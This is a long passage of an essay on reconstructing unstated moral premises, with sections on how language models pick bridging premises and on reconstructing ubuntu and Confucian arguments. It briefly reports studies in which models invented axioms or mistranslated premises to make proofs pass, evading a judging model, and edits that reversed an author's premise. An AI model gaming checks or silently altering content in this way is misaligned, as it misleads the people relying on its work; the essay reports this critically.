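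Argumentation schemes don't narrow the choice of missing premise much. In one tweet that Pastor and Oostdijk discuss, the writer tells a politician who mandated a "useless vaccine" and took away people's rights that they should go to jail. The scheme is argument from moral judgment, and the missing premise is that such an action is morally wrong. This premise correctly completes the scheme, but it leaves open whether the action is wrong because it restricted freedom, endangered people or wasted money.

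### One argument, four principles

Suppose a letter to a newspaper contains the sentence "Factory farming causes great suffering, so it should be abolished." As a reconstruction:

1. Factory farming causes great suffering.
2. [A moral bridging premise.]
3. So factory farming should be abolished.

At least four principles could fill line 2:

- Welfare: society should adopt whichever policy produces the most well-being overall, and abolishing factory farming would do so.
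- Rights: animals have a right not to suffer for human benefit, and society should abolish any practice that violates it.
- Cruelty: it is cruel to cause great suffering for the sake of cheap food, and society should abolish cruel practices.
- Care: people who breed animals and control their lives owe them decent care, and society should abolish any kind of farming that causes them great suffering instead.

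Each premise makes the argument valid once the reconstructor adds some uncontroversial facts, such as that the suffering falls on the animals. The welfare premise is outcome-based, the rights premise rule-based and the cruelty premise character-based, in the terms of *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026). The care premise is about what people owe to those who depend on them.

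The welfare premise commits the author to counting every effect on welfare, including cheap protein for poor families and jobs for farm workers. Great suffering is then not enough to establish the conclusion, because a practice can cause a lot of suffering and still do more good than harm, as surgery did before anaesthetics. The author would also have to accept painful experiments on a few hundred mice if they led to a cure for malaria. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) summarises critics' objections to such theories, which are that good enough results could justify troubling acts and that nobody can reliably predict all the consequences. A critic of this argument would start by asking for figures on the practice's benefits and harms.

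With the rights premise, the amount of suffering doesn't matter. A farm that made a single pig suffer for human benefit would violate the right, so the argument doesn't need the word "great" in line 1. The author also has to oppose the malaria experiments, however many lives they would save, which raises the common objection that such rules are too rigid. A critic may also deny that animals have rights at all, perhaps because animals can't respect the rights of others, although the same reasoning would exclude human infants.

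An author who relies on the cruelty premise is criticising people as well as a practice, and would presumably want to abolish bullfighting too. But a woman who works in a chicken shed to feed her children, and hates what she sees there, doesn't seem cruel. Even if the owners are cruel, whether the law should forbid a vice is a further question, since nobody proposes to outlaw stinginess.

The care premise depends on a relationship, so it extends to puppy farms and badly run zoos but gives the author no reason to help wild deer that starve in winter, even if they suffer just as much. It is weakest as support for the claim that farms should be "abolished". When a nursing home neglects its residents, we normally demand better care rather than an end to nursing homes, so a critic can accept the duty of care and still conclude that farms need reform.

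If the list contains only the welfare premise, a reader may decide that cheap meat does more good than harm and reject the conclusion. An author who was thinking of rights would consider that balance of good and harm irrelevant.

### How a model comes to pick one

At least four things could influence which principle a model writes in line 2, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The most obvious source of a machine's own moral premises is its training text. If sentences about animal suffering are often followed by talk of reducing harm, the model may write a welfare premise because it is the most likely continuation. This is conjecture, but researchers have shown more generally that models lean towards some moral considerations before any training in how to behave. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies that found such leanings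 in base models, which have only learned to predict text. In *MoralReason* (2025), a small base model favoured reasons about virtue when the prompt contained no words from any ethical theory. The researchers suggest this is "possibly" due to its training text.

Experiments show more directly that later training can change the moral reasons a model gives. *MoralReason* used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing the desired outputs. After the model was trained in utilitarian reasoning, which aims at the most well-being overall, its scores for deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) and virtue fell almost to zero. Training for deontology also worked, though less completely, and virtue was difficult to train.

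Samway and colleagues found smaller shifts from more ordinary training. They gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups of people. A second model sorted the stated reasons into sixteen kinds, half of them consequentialist (about outcomes) and half deontological. The score is the consequentialist share minus the deontological share, so it runs from −1 to +1. Four models had published versions from before and after preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After tuning, the three larger models moved towards deontology by 0.05 to 0.15, and the smallest moved 0.07 the other way. In five of six comparisons, models trained to reason at length gave more consequentialist reasons than similar models without that training.

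So training can move a model's reasons in either direction. The claim that commercial training favours a particular bridging premise for a text about farms is conjecture. Raters may well prefer answers whose principles few people object to, in which case a model would learn to supply bland principles.

The wording of a prompt also affects a model's moral reasoning, at least when the model gives its own opinion. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tested twelve open models on four datasets and found that prompts built around value systems and ethical theories, including care ethics, affected both the judgements and the reasoning. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) posed each of its trolley problems under ten ethical framings, including altruism and egoism, to compare the framings. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the language a prompt is written in also affects the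 moral vocabulary in a model's explanations.

One comparison by Samway and colleagues seems particularly relevant to reconstruction. When models reasoned before deciding, their average score was 0.052, or about 53 consequentialist reasons to 47 deontological ones. When they decided first and then explained, it was 0.230, or about 62 to 38. (Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning before a decision as mostly deontological, but their own average is slightly consequentialist, largely because of the dilemmas about age.) Reconstruction resembles deciding first, because the reconstructor always has the conclusion before looking for the missing reason. If the effect carries over, models will supply welfare premises more often than their ordinary reasoning would suggest. But nobody has shown that it carries over when the conclusion is somebody else's.

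The remaining influence is pressure from a validity check, and the evidence for it comes from logic puzzles and law. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) had models translate English premises into a formal language and prove or refute a conclusion. Models rarely invented premises to complete a proof when they did the whole task in one step, even under conditions designed to encourage it. When the researchers separated translation from proof, GPT-5 made up axioms at the proof stage, and DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises at the translation stage. Comparing the output of the two stages exposed GPT-5's additions, but a judging model failed to detect DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations.

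*Know Your Limits* (2026) found a related pattern in contracts. Models often answered that a statement followed from a clause when a solver could not derive it because the formal version lacked the assumption connecting the two. In one example, the clause only required each party to return materials on request, but the model's translation added permissions and survival clauses.

In the logic puzzles, a model could always answer "uncertain", but a system like GAAR rarely allows this because it sends back most invalid drafts. A validity check therefore plausibly leads models to insert moral principles, but the count of implicit premises in GAAR's output can't confirm this because it doesn't separate moral premises from factual ones.

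### Bridges made to order

Two studies by Feng and Hunter illustrate how readily a model can produce a missing premise on demand. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), they gave DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and asked for two chains of reasoning. The helpful chain had to lead from the premise to the claim, and the non-helpful chain from the same premise to something that contradicted the claim or was neutral about it. Each chain had one to three statements of fewer than ten words each.

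A program then translated all the sentences into logical formulas, and a solver tested whether the premise and the chain together entailed the claim. The program treated phrases with similar meanings as the same, so "a tiger is walking" could support "a tiger is moving". The test items came from a set of very short stories with a missing middle and from Habernal and colleagues' reader comments. Each figure in the table is based on 250 items and shows how often the solver found the claim entailed when it should have been.

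| Added between premise and claim | Stories | Reader comments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One statement by the model | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two statements by the model | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three statements by the model | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The model's premises closed the gap far more often than the ones in the datasets, but that doesn't make them better readings. The model was instructed to end at the claim, and short literal sentences are probably easier for the program to match. The "nothing" row also shows how loose the matching is. In one story, Jane teaches piano, and the claim to derive is that she spent the morning with coffee and a book. The start of a story hardly ever entails its end, yet the solver found that it did in about half the cases. With a moral text, a program that matches this loosely might match "harmful" to "wrong"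 and accept an argument that has no moral premise.

In the follow-up study, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) told the model whether one statement supported or attacked another and asked for premises that would produce that relation. The statements came from 112 short argumentative texts in which experts had marked what supports or attacks what. The sample had 420 pairs, divided equally between support, attack and no relation, and the unrelated pairs got no added premises. The solver then sorted the pairs into the three classes. It was right for about 42.6% with no added premises, 51.2% with one and 55.5% with four, compared with a third for guessing. Because the model was given the relation, these figures don't measure whether it can work out how two statements are related, and Feng and Hunter didn't intend them to.

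One example pairs the premise that landfills produce a lot of odour with the claim that they are bad for handling our trash. When asked for a single missing premise, the model generated "Odor is a negative environmental impact." When asked for a chain of premises, it generated a longer argument that odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases. These gases pollute the air and so harm human health, which shows that the waste is inadequately managed. The original writer complained about a smell, and may have meant only that living near a landfill is unpleasant. The chain turns this complaint into an argument about public health, which would seem to be refuted if someone showed that the gases are harmless.

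The model could write a bridge for support or attack, whichever the researchers requested. Confirming the bridge with a solver was harder. With five added premises, the solver recognised only about half of the supporting pairs and half of the attacking ones, though the translator may have caused some of those failures. For reconstructing arguments, the important result is that the model wrote bridges easily. If it can produce a plausible premise for either side, producing one is very weak evidence that the author relied on it. Given a premise about the suffering on factory farms, it could presumably argue just as fluently that cheap food prevents hunger, that hunger matters more, and that the farms should stay.

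### What happens to content when a model rewrites a text

Neither these experiments nor the studies of summarising and editing count the moral premises that models insert when they reconstruct arguments. The summarising and editing studies do measure how far a model's version of a text departs from the original, so they offer useful indirect evidence.

The study closest to this question examines news summaries. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, had eight media experts compare summaries of 24 articles by Llama-3-70B and explain the differences. One fault the experts could report was moral framing added to a neutral passage. This fault made up 2.6% of the comments on summaries from a plain prompt, 14.3% when the model was told to preserve the article's moral framing, and 23.4% when it first had to list the morally loaded words. Liscio and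 colleagues suggest that models without proper guidance may project their own moral biases onto neutral text.

The counts are small, since the percentages fit one comment out of 38, seven out of 49 and eleven out of 47. The plain prompt had a different fault, as 57.9% of the comments on its summaries were about lost moral framing. A fifth method used a classifier trained on human annotations to pick out the loaded words, and it kept additions down to 2.4% without losing much. Asking a model to attend to the morality of a text may therefore make it add moral framing, but the effect seems to depend heavily on how one asks.

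Summaries of science offer a more direct test of the step from "is" to "ought". *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Summaries by the three worst models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) contained broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, while those by Claude models did so much less often. Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broader conclusion.

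Most of that is about scope, as when a finding about particular patients becomes a claim about patients in general. Peters and Chin-Yee also counted shifts from description to recommendation. For example, an abstract reported results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet", and the summary concluded that doctors should consider the diet. In the four older models for which they give the breakdown, this happened in 0.5% to 5% of summaries. With a plain prompt, the reverse shift was slightly more common in all four. These figures give little support to the idea that models habitually turn facts into advice. But reconstructing an argument, unlike summarising a text, involves filling gaps.

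Editing can damage an argument even when nobody asks for changes to its content. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". A model asked to edit only the grammar reversed the premise, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion. Across the essays, the models' revisions changed the text much more than the students' own revisions did, and all shifted it in a similar direction. Abdulhai and colleagues measured these shifts with sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), which also reflect style, so part of the difference may be in tone.

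*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports less alarming results. On a similar measure, 91,953 abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions stayed close in meaning to the originals, apart from some lost numbers and names. The study doesn't estimate how often the substance changed, and a rewrite can score as very similar even if it adds a "should" that wasn't in the original.

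### Checking the premises a model supplies

A reconstructor can do several things about this, and the order matters because each check uses the results of the ones before it.

Start by giving every line a provenance label, which records whether it was quoted, paraphrased, inferred from the text or supplied by the reconstructor. A second label for the kind of claim is also useful. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, sorts premises into facts about the present or past, forecasts, and evaluations. With both labels, the welfare version of the letter looks like this:

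1. Factory farming causes great suffering. (quoted, fact)
2. Society should adopt whichever policy produces the most well-being overall. (supplied, evaluation)
3. Abolishing factory farming would produce the most well-being overall. (supplied, forecast)
4. So factory farming should be abolished. (paraphrased, evaluation)

The labels show that the author contributed one fact and the verdict. They also separate the forecast, which an economist could investigate, from the principle, which data couldn't settle. But a label is only another claim by the reconstructor. Software can confirm that a line was quoted by searching for it in the text, but telling "inferred" from "supplied" takes judgement, and a model may well label a principle it supplied as "inferred". The second label is also hard to apply to some words, such as "cruel", which both describes what somebody does and condemns it.

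The next step is to delete each supplied premise in turn and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the premise was unnecessary and can go. If it doesn't, the reader learns what the premise was for. Without line 3 above, abolition no longer follows, so the welfare reading depends on a forecast that isn't in the letter. A solver can run this test automatically, as long as no model can put the missing premise back. The test shows that the argument has a gap there, but not that the author had this premise in mind, since all four principles about factory farming would pass. It can also mislead when either of two supplied premises would be enough alone, because deleting just one makes no difference.

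The next step is to ask for rival bridges, preferably by kind (one about outcomes, one about rules, one about character, one about care). Each should come from a separate run, because a model that has just written a welfare premise may produce three variations on it. The rivals won't be equally good. *MoReBench* (2025) told models which moral theory to use and scored their reasoning against experts' criteria. Averages were about 65% for both utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, but virtue ethics scores ranged from 27.9% to 74.7%, depending on the model. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) adds that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own. A cruelty premise may therefore look weak because the model wrote it badly. The opposite danger is that a list of four bridges suggests more doubt than the text warrants, since models produce them so easily on request. If the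 letter had opened with "animals have rights", three of the four would be unnecessary.

After writing out the rival premises, the reconstructor should check them against the author's other writing, since each implies something about what else she would say. Suppose the letter-writer defends on her blog animal experiments that lead to important medicines. This counts heavily against the rights premise. If she also writes that she would close the farms even if it made everyone slightly worse off, that counts against the welfare premise too. The reconstructor should cite the passages, because a model may otherwise attribute to a well-known author whatever people generally say about her. An author's other writing is the best evidence available, but often there isn't any. Authors also change their minds, contradict themselves and use arguments they think their readers will like, so a commitment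 from ten years ago may have nothing to do with the letter.

If several bridging premises are still possible, the machine should prefer the weakest sufficient one, the premise that claims least while still taking the argument to its conclusion. This is fairer to the author, who then has less to answer for. Taken literally, this advice always leads back to the uninformative associated conditional. A more useful version is to choose the weakest premise that still gives a reason. In the factory farming argument, that might be that society should abolish any practice that causes great suffering without a good enough justification, together with the claim that factory farming has none. People who hold any of the four principles could accept that, but they would disagree about what counts as a justification, so the compromise conceals the part of the argument that a critic most needs to examine.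 It would also be unfaithful to an author who meant something stronger.

When no evidence settles which premise the author meant, the reconstruction should leave the gap open. Line 2 can read "[Unstated: why suffering on this scale calls for abolition. The letter fits reasons of welfare, rights, cruelty or care.]" This leaves the argument incomplete, so a system that accepts only valid arguments will reject the most accurate reconstruction it could give. An open gap also gives less help to readers who want to evaluate the argument. It may make the author look careless, even though most people leave such premises out and her readers may have understood her. A reconstructor can also abuse this option by declaring a gap undecidable to avoid reading her blog.

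Every reconstruction depends on the reconstructor's judgement. The reconstructor has to decide what counts as an inference, which rivals to request, how much weight to give an old blog post and when to give up. Even the choice of welfare, rights, cruelty and care leaves out other possibilities, such as a religious duty of stewardship over animals. A reconstructor who claims to have added nothing is probably mistaken. Still, some reconstructions are less intrusive than others, which answers the sceptic who calls the effort pointless. The label "supplied, evaluation" beside line 2 gives a reader a reason she would otherwise lack to cross out the line, write in the principle she thinks the author meant, and check whether the argument still works.

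## Reconstructing arguments from unfamiliar moral traditions

A reader can replace a supplied premise with a better one only if she has some idea what the author would have said. She probably does if the text is a letter about factory farming. But she may want a reconstruction of a Confucian commentary or a ruling in Islamic law because she knows little about the tradition, and then she depends on the reconstructor to supply the right premises.

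The reconstructor can fail the reader by presenting a crude version of the tradition that she will easily refute. It can also translate the tradition into a theory she already knows and lose whatever was different about it. The translated version is harder to catch because it looks respectable.

### Crude versions

In *Straw Men, Weak Men, and Hollow Men*, Aikin and Casey (2011) distinguish three forms of the straw man fallacy. Confucian teaching about what children owe their parents can illustrate all three.

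In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks Confucius whether obeying his father is enough to make a son filial. Confucius answers, with some exasperation, that a son must argue with a father who is about to do wrong. A critic who claimed that Confucius told sons to obey their fathers in everything, and objected that some fathers order terrible things, would be attacking a straw man, because the claim misstates what Confucius said.

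A weak man is a view that somebody actually holds, picked because it is the easiest to attack. *The Twenty-Four Exemplars of Filial Piety*, a popular collection of old stories, praises a poor man who sets out to bury his small son alive so that his mother will have enough food. He strikes gold while digging, and the boy lives. A critic can quote this story accurately and still mislead people by presenting it as the strongest Confucian view. In *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, Ribeiro (2008) asks whether ordinary teaching involves this mistake, since choosing a weak opponent misrepresents the overall state of a debate. Both a lecturer with one week for Chinese ethics and a model with room for five premises have to be selective.

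A hollow man is an argument attributed to an opponent when nobody has actually made it. "Eastern ethics holds that the individual doesn't matter" names no author, text or school, so nobody can check it. A model is likely to make this mistake when a user asks for "the Buddhist argument against euthanasia" without supplying a text, because the model has to supply both the argument and someone who makes it.

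Aikin and Casey allow that each form can be legitimate. For example, the story about the buried child is a fair target if a teacher holds it up as an ideal. But they point out in a later chapter, *Straw man* (2017), that people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct representation. So the people who most need a reconstruction of an unfamiliar tradition are the least able to notice a straw man in it.

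### Familiar versions

*Ubuntu* is a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa that roughly means humanness. People often explain it with the maxim "a person is a person through other persons". A reconstructor might turn that into:

1. [People are better off when they help one another.]
2. [One ought to do what makes people better off.]
3. So one ought to help other people.

Any utilitarian could accept this argument, and it makes some sense of the maxim. But many people who use the maxim also mean that nobody becomes or remains a person alone. The reconstruction omits this idea, the one part a utilitarian would have had to think about.

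Stevens reports Claire Lockard's 2023 argument that this regularly happens to minority speakers. Mainstream interpreters, who have the larger audience, read a minority speaker's argument charitably by bringing it closer to what the mainstream already thinks. This egocentric charity lets them acknowledge the contribution without the discomfort of dealing with a real difference. Because the adapted version is easier to understand and less challenging, it may overshadow the original, whose challenge to the established view is then lost.

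Some philosophers have made a similar complaint about Davidson's principle of charity, calling it a kind of intellectual imperialism. *The Principle of Charity and Intercultural Communication* (Dresner, 2011) collects several replies. The most helpful is that Davidson needs people to agree about mundane things, such as whether the cat is on the table. People who agree about such things can still disagree about ethics as much as they like, so a reconstructor can understand every word of a Zulu speaker's remark about persons without making her ethics agree with anyone else's.

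### Metz's search for a principle

Thaddeus Metz's work on ubuntu is an unusually explicit example of a person reconstructing a moral tradition. In *The Motivation for "Toward an African Moral Theory"*, Metz recalls that when he moved from the United States to Johannesburg, people kept asking what he thought of ubuntu and he had to say he didn't know. He read the literature and found it hard to apply. A judge deciding how to punish an offender gets little help from "a person is a person through other persons". A list of values such as compassion and respect doesn't help more, because the judge still has to decide whether to be compassionate towards the victim or the offender. Metz wanted a single principle of right action that he could compare with Kant's or the utilitarians'.

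He published "Toward an African Moral Theory" in 2007, and a revised edition appears in Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017). Metz begins with twelve moral judgements that a good theory should imply and explain. Six are, he thinks, about equally common among Africans and Westerners. It is wrong, at least other things being equal, to kill innocent people for money, to have sex with someone without her consent, to deceive, to steal what one doesn't need, to break a promise for a small gain, and to discriminate by race. The other six are more common in sub-Saharan Africa. It is wrong, again other things being equal:

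- to make policy over people's dissent instead of seeking consensus;
- to make retribution the central aim of criminal justice instead of reconciliation;
- to create wealth mainly by competing instead of cooperating;
- to distribute wealth mainly by individual rights instead of need;
- to ignore other people and the community's customs;
- to fail to marry and have children.

Metz describes these as "tendencies, not essences" and doesn't claim that every African society holds them. He then tests six principles found in or suggested by the literature.

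| | An action is right insofar as it | Metz's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | respects human dignity | If dignity means free choice, this doesn't explain duties to uphold tradition or have children. If it means human life, it doesn't explain what is wrong with a lie that endangers nobody. |
| U2 | promotes other people's well-being | Secret theft or discrimination might raise well-being overall. |
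| U3 | promotes other people's well-being without violating rights | Consensus, cooperation and tradition are often inefficient ways to raise well-being. |
| U4 | develops one's own humanity through good relationships with others | It gives the wrong basic reason for helping people. |
| U5 | shows solidarity with groups whose survival is threatened | It is too narrow to cover promises, rituals and family life. |
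| U6 | produces harmony and reduces discord | It is vague, and needs limits on how one may produce harmony. |

Metz defends U6, which he takes from remarks by Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who led South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. To make it less vague, he divides harmony into two parts. One is shared identity, meaning that people think of themselves as "we" and pursue common goals. The party that enforced apartheid had a strong shared identity, so that alone can't be enough. The other is good will, which Metz illustrates with two strangers in separate rooms who keep pressing buttons that bring each other meals or money. He thinks it would be better still if they knew each other and acted together. Harmony in his sense needs both, and he compares it to friendship or a broad kind of love.

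The combination explains his list quite well. Lying to people and robbing them are unfriendly. When a group reaches consensus, its members share an identity in a way that a majority and the minority it outvoted don't. Punishing someone only because he deserves it doesn't aim at good will between him and anyone else.

The most interesting choice is between U4 and U6, because Metz says U4 is probably the dominant interpretation in the literature. His first objection to U4 is a case in which you will die without a new kidney and nobody will give you one. You must stay alive to keep developing your humanity, so U4 seems to let you kill someone for a kidney. A defender can add a ban on violating rights. The repaired principle still has trouble with parents who die to save their children, since dying ends their development, but a defender can answer that such a sacrifice expresses more humanity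 than a longer life would. Metz grants this for the sake of argument and concedes that the repaired U4 probably implies all twelve judgements. He still rejects it because he thinks the basic reason to help people should be that it is good for them, whereas under U4 the basic reason is that helping makes the helper a better person.

That is a respectable argument in moral philosophy, but it isn't one of the twelve judgements. Metz ultimately rejected the most common reading because of his view about what makes a good explanation, and he gives no evidence that this view is widespread among the people whose ethics he is reconstructing. Jason van Niekerk, one of his critics, argued the same year that a self-development principle accounts for the African judgements at least as well as U6. A reconstructor could reasonably follow Metz to get the strongest theory, but should have kept U4 if the aim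 was to report what most writers on ubuntu think.

### Whether the format distorts the thought

Mogobe Ramose, a South African philosopher whose work Metz had cited, objected to the whole enterprise and called Metz's result "a cadaverous caricature of ubuntu". In *But Hans Kelsen was not born in Africa*, Ramose (2007) compares the enterprise to the legal theory of Hans Kelsen, who traced the validity of all the laws in a legal system to one basic norm. Ramose thinks African ethics needs no such norm. He points to Kwasi Wiredu and Bénézet Bujo, who analyse African moral thought critically and systematically and, as he reads them, implicitly reject the search for a basic norm as "unAfrican".

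In *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory*, Metz replies to critics of his search for a single moral principle. He says the search doesn't commit him to an ethics that never changes, and that it may show that several principles are needed. He answers the complaint that his method is Western with an analogy. If Western science proved that a plant indigenous to South Africa could heal people, the treatment would still be South African. Likewise, he argues, a principle found in African writers and supported by African judgements is African even if an analytic philosopher tested it.

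The analogy works if testing leaves the plant unchanged, and the dispute is largely about whether Metz's method leaves ubuntu unchanged. Futter (2016), in *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*, gives good reasons to doubt that it does. He applies the same method to *sophrosyne*, an ancient Greek ideal that translators render imperfectly as temperance, moderation or soundness of mind. In a series of short dialogues, a visitor questions a Spartan. The Spartan agrees that it is fine for the young to honour their parents and shameful to steal, but denies that both are matters of *sophrosyne*, because theft belongs under justice. With courage in mind, he denies that *sophrosyne* is the greatest virtue, and he also denies that it is the same thing as virtue. When the visitor asks whether it is *right* for a young man to marry, the Spartan won't say yes or no, because he has no concept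 of *right*.

Ubuntu could be one virtue among several, the most important virtue, or another name for virtue as a whole. Metz can't distinguish these possibilities with his procedure, because he begins by pooling twelve judgements about actions and looks for one principle behind them all. Tutu explains the word by describing a kind of person, one who is generous, hospitable and compassionate. Futter cites interviews in which South Africans explained ubuntu through kindness, forgiveness and empathy. If they are right that ubuntu is a specific virtue, using it to explain why racial discrimination is wrong stretches the concept a long way. Futter also notes that the literature on ubuntu hardly mentions courage, although the Zulu, for example, were famous for prizing it. A reconstruction of "African ethics" from ubuntu alone may therefore leave out something that matters a good deal to the people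 it describes.

Etieyibo (2016), in *African Philosophy in the Eyes of the West*, objects instead to the individual rights that Metz adds to U6 to limit what one may do for the sake of harmony. Without them, U6 might let a doctor kill one healthy patient and give her organs to three others, if that would produce more harmony in the long run. Etieyibo argues that adding these rights fits ubuntu to Western liberalism, since a truly communitarian theory puts the community's good before the individual's rights. He calls the move culturally imperialistic, though he accepts that Metz had good intentions.

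This objection is less persuasive than Futter's. Etieyibo takes his account of what communitarians must believe largely from a debate between North American philosophers, including Charles Taylor and Michael Sandel, so his standard isn't obviously more African than Metz's. And a chatbot that told people ubuntu permits killing patients for their organs would be presenting a straw man, as most people who value ubuntu would presumably say. We can settle whether the limits belong in the theory by looking for them in African sources. Metz begins to do this in a note citing a study of Tutu's theology, but one note is weak support for such a large addition.

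Metz also wanted a theory that differed from the dominant Western ones, which a reader of the finished principle wouldn't suspect. Ramose pressed him on Wiredu, who had written that the Akan people of Ghana ground morality in sympathetic impartiality, the idea behind the golden rule. Metz admitted that he should have discussed this view, but said it was "obviously not a contender" because he was looking for something different from what prevails in the West. He also argues that it can't justify punishment, since no judge would like to be punished. Selecting for difference is the reverse of assimilation, and it makes a tradition look more exotic than it is by discarding whatever its members share with everyone else.

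Metz also decided in advance that the theory would be secular. One reason he gives for the African preference for reconciliation over retribution is that some communities respond to crime to appease angry ancestors, who might otherwise harm everyone. Another is that a crime breaks a relationship, which needs mending. His theory keeps the second reason and doesn't need the first. He thinks many African societies are best understood as holding that morality doesn't depend on God, but says he isn't trying to prove this. *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory* describes a continuing dispute over whether leaving out religion and metaphysics makes the theory less African. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, argues that Metz himself relies on metaphysics when he derives people's moral status from their properties, and asks whether he rejects only African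 metaphysics.

Metz acknowledges nearly all of this. He calls the project constructive and warns readers not to take the theory as representative of African societies. A machine may repeat the principle without the warning. It might write, "Ubuntu holds that an act is right insofar as it promotes harmony," which is more confident than anything Metz claims and presents one contested proposal as the view of a whole continent.

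### The child at the well

Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, asks his readers to imagine someone who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. Anyone would feel alarm and compassion. They wouldn't feel it to get on good terms with the parents, to be praised by their neighbours, or because they disliked the sound of the child's cries. Mencius says we can see from this that whoever lacks a heart of compassion is not human, and that this heart is the *duan* of benevolence. A reconstructor might write:

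1. Anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel compassion.
2. They would not feel it for the sake of some advantage.
3. [If everyone would feel compassion without seeking an advantage, everyone has the *duan* of benevolence.]
4. So everyone has the *duan* of benevolence.

The list has some basis, since the passage does contain an inference, but it makes line 1 look like a psychological generalisation, which a critic could refute by pointing to one psychopath. Mencius seems to offer more direct evidence, the alarm a reader notices in herself when she imagines the child. Elsewhere he reminds a king that he once spared an ox on its way to be sacrificed because he couldn't bear its frightened look, and tells him that the same heart is enough to make him a true king, if only he would turn it towards his people. Scholars disagree about whether he is arguing that the king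 is inconsistent or doing something closer to coaching, by helping him recognise and extend a feeling he already has. On the coaching view, a numbered list omits what the passage mainly does. The reconstructor could put a line above the list: "Mencius asks the reader to imagine this and notice her own reaction."

The word *duan* can also be read in more than one way. Many English translators write "sprout", which suggests that compassion is the small beginning of something that has to grow. Zhu Xi, the most influential commentator of the twelfth century, explains it as the loose end of a thread that shows there is something inside. On his reading, benevolence is already there in full, and compassion is how it shows. These are different theories of human nature with different advice about how to become good, and a reconstructor who writes "sprout" without comment has already chosen one of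 them.

### How language models portray groups and traditions

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) asked four models to answer questions as members of sixteen demographic identities, and compared the results with answers from studies involving 3,200 people. The models tended to sound more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members, and their answers varied less than people's did. Wang and colleagues attribute the first problem to training text, which seldom records who wrote it, so the text associated with a group is often written about its members rather than by them. They attribute the second to training that rewards the most likely answer. Changing the prompts and settings reduced both problems but didn't eliminate them.

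An outsider's imitation of a tradition presents the familiar version under another name, and flattening a group removes its internal disagreements. However, the study asked about people's opinions and experiences, not texts. A model given the *Mencius* and three commentaries has much better evidence than one told only to "answer as a Confucian". The models it tested, which included GPT-4, are also several generations old.

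Tests on Islamic law come closer to the reconstructor's task. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, Bouchekif and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 1,000 multiple-choice questions on inheritance rules, which assign fixed shares to particular relatives. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 got more than 90% right. Four others scored below 50%. These included ALLaM and Fanar, which Saudi and Qatari institutions built for Arabic, so a model's place of origin evidently doesn't guarantee that it knows the local tradition.

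Inheritance law suits a machine because its rules are explicit and most questions have one correct answer. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif and colleagues (2025) gave models the harder task of producing rulings according to each of the four main Sunni schools of law, in Arabic and in English. They also tested whether the models would decline to answer when they lacked the relevant knowledge. Accuracy varied by school, and every model did worse in Arabic, the language of the classical texts. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but Gemini and Fanar were better at declining. For a reader who can't check the answer, a model's ability to decline when it should may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

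Neither test asked a model to write out the reasoning in a passage, so neither measures assimilation. A model could give the right ruling for a school but supply a reason that the school's jurists would reject. The scores do suggest that recent models know a good deal about at least one large, well-documented tradition. It would be rash to expect the same for a tradition that is mainly oral or that has been written about mostly by outsiders.

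### Working from the tradition's own materials

A reconstructor should start from a named text and, for an unfamiliar tradition, add the commentaries that adherents use. Stevens notes that an emic description of a practice, one given in insiders' own terms, is only possible within a detailed account of the whole culture. Nobody can supply such an account for every paragraph, but a good commentary contains much of it. The reconstructor can then cite a passage for each line of the argument, which also protects against hollow men (arguments that nobody has made). If the tradition is oral, the reconstructor has to use records of what people say instead, such as the interviews that Futter cites.

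Before writing any premises, the reconstructor should ask whether the passage praises a character, states a rule, describes a ritual or tells a story. If the reconstructor turns any of these into a principle of right action, they should tell the reader about the change. Changing "A filial son argues with his father when his father is about to do wrong" to "a son ought to argue with his father when his father is about to do wrong" loses little, but turning "she has ubuntu" into a test for every action loses more.

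Key terms should stay untranslated where a translation would decide the issue, as it does with *duan*, and a note should give the main options and who holds each. Spelling can matter too. In *Better see than look at Ramose*, Ramose (2022) distinguishes *ubu-ntu*, which he treats as a philosophical concept, from the everyday word *ubuntu*, and a reconstruction that dropped the hyphen would merge the two. Words that lose nothing in English, such as "well" and "child", should be translated, because a newcomer can't evaluate a list full of untranslated terms.

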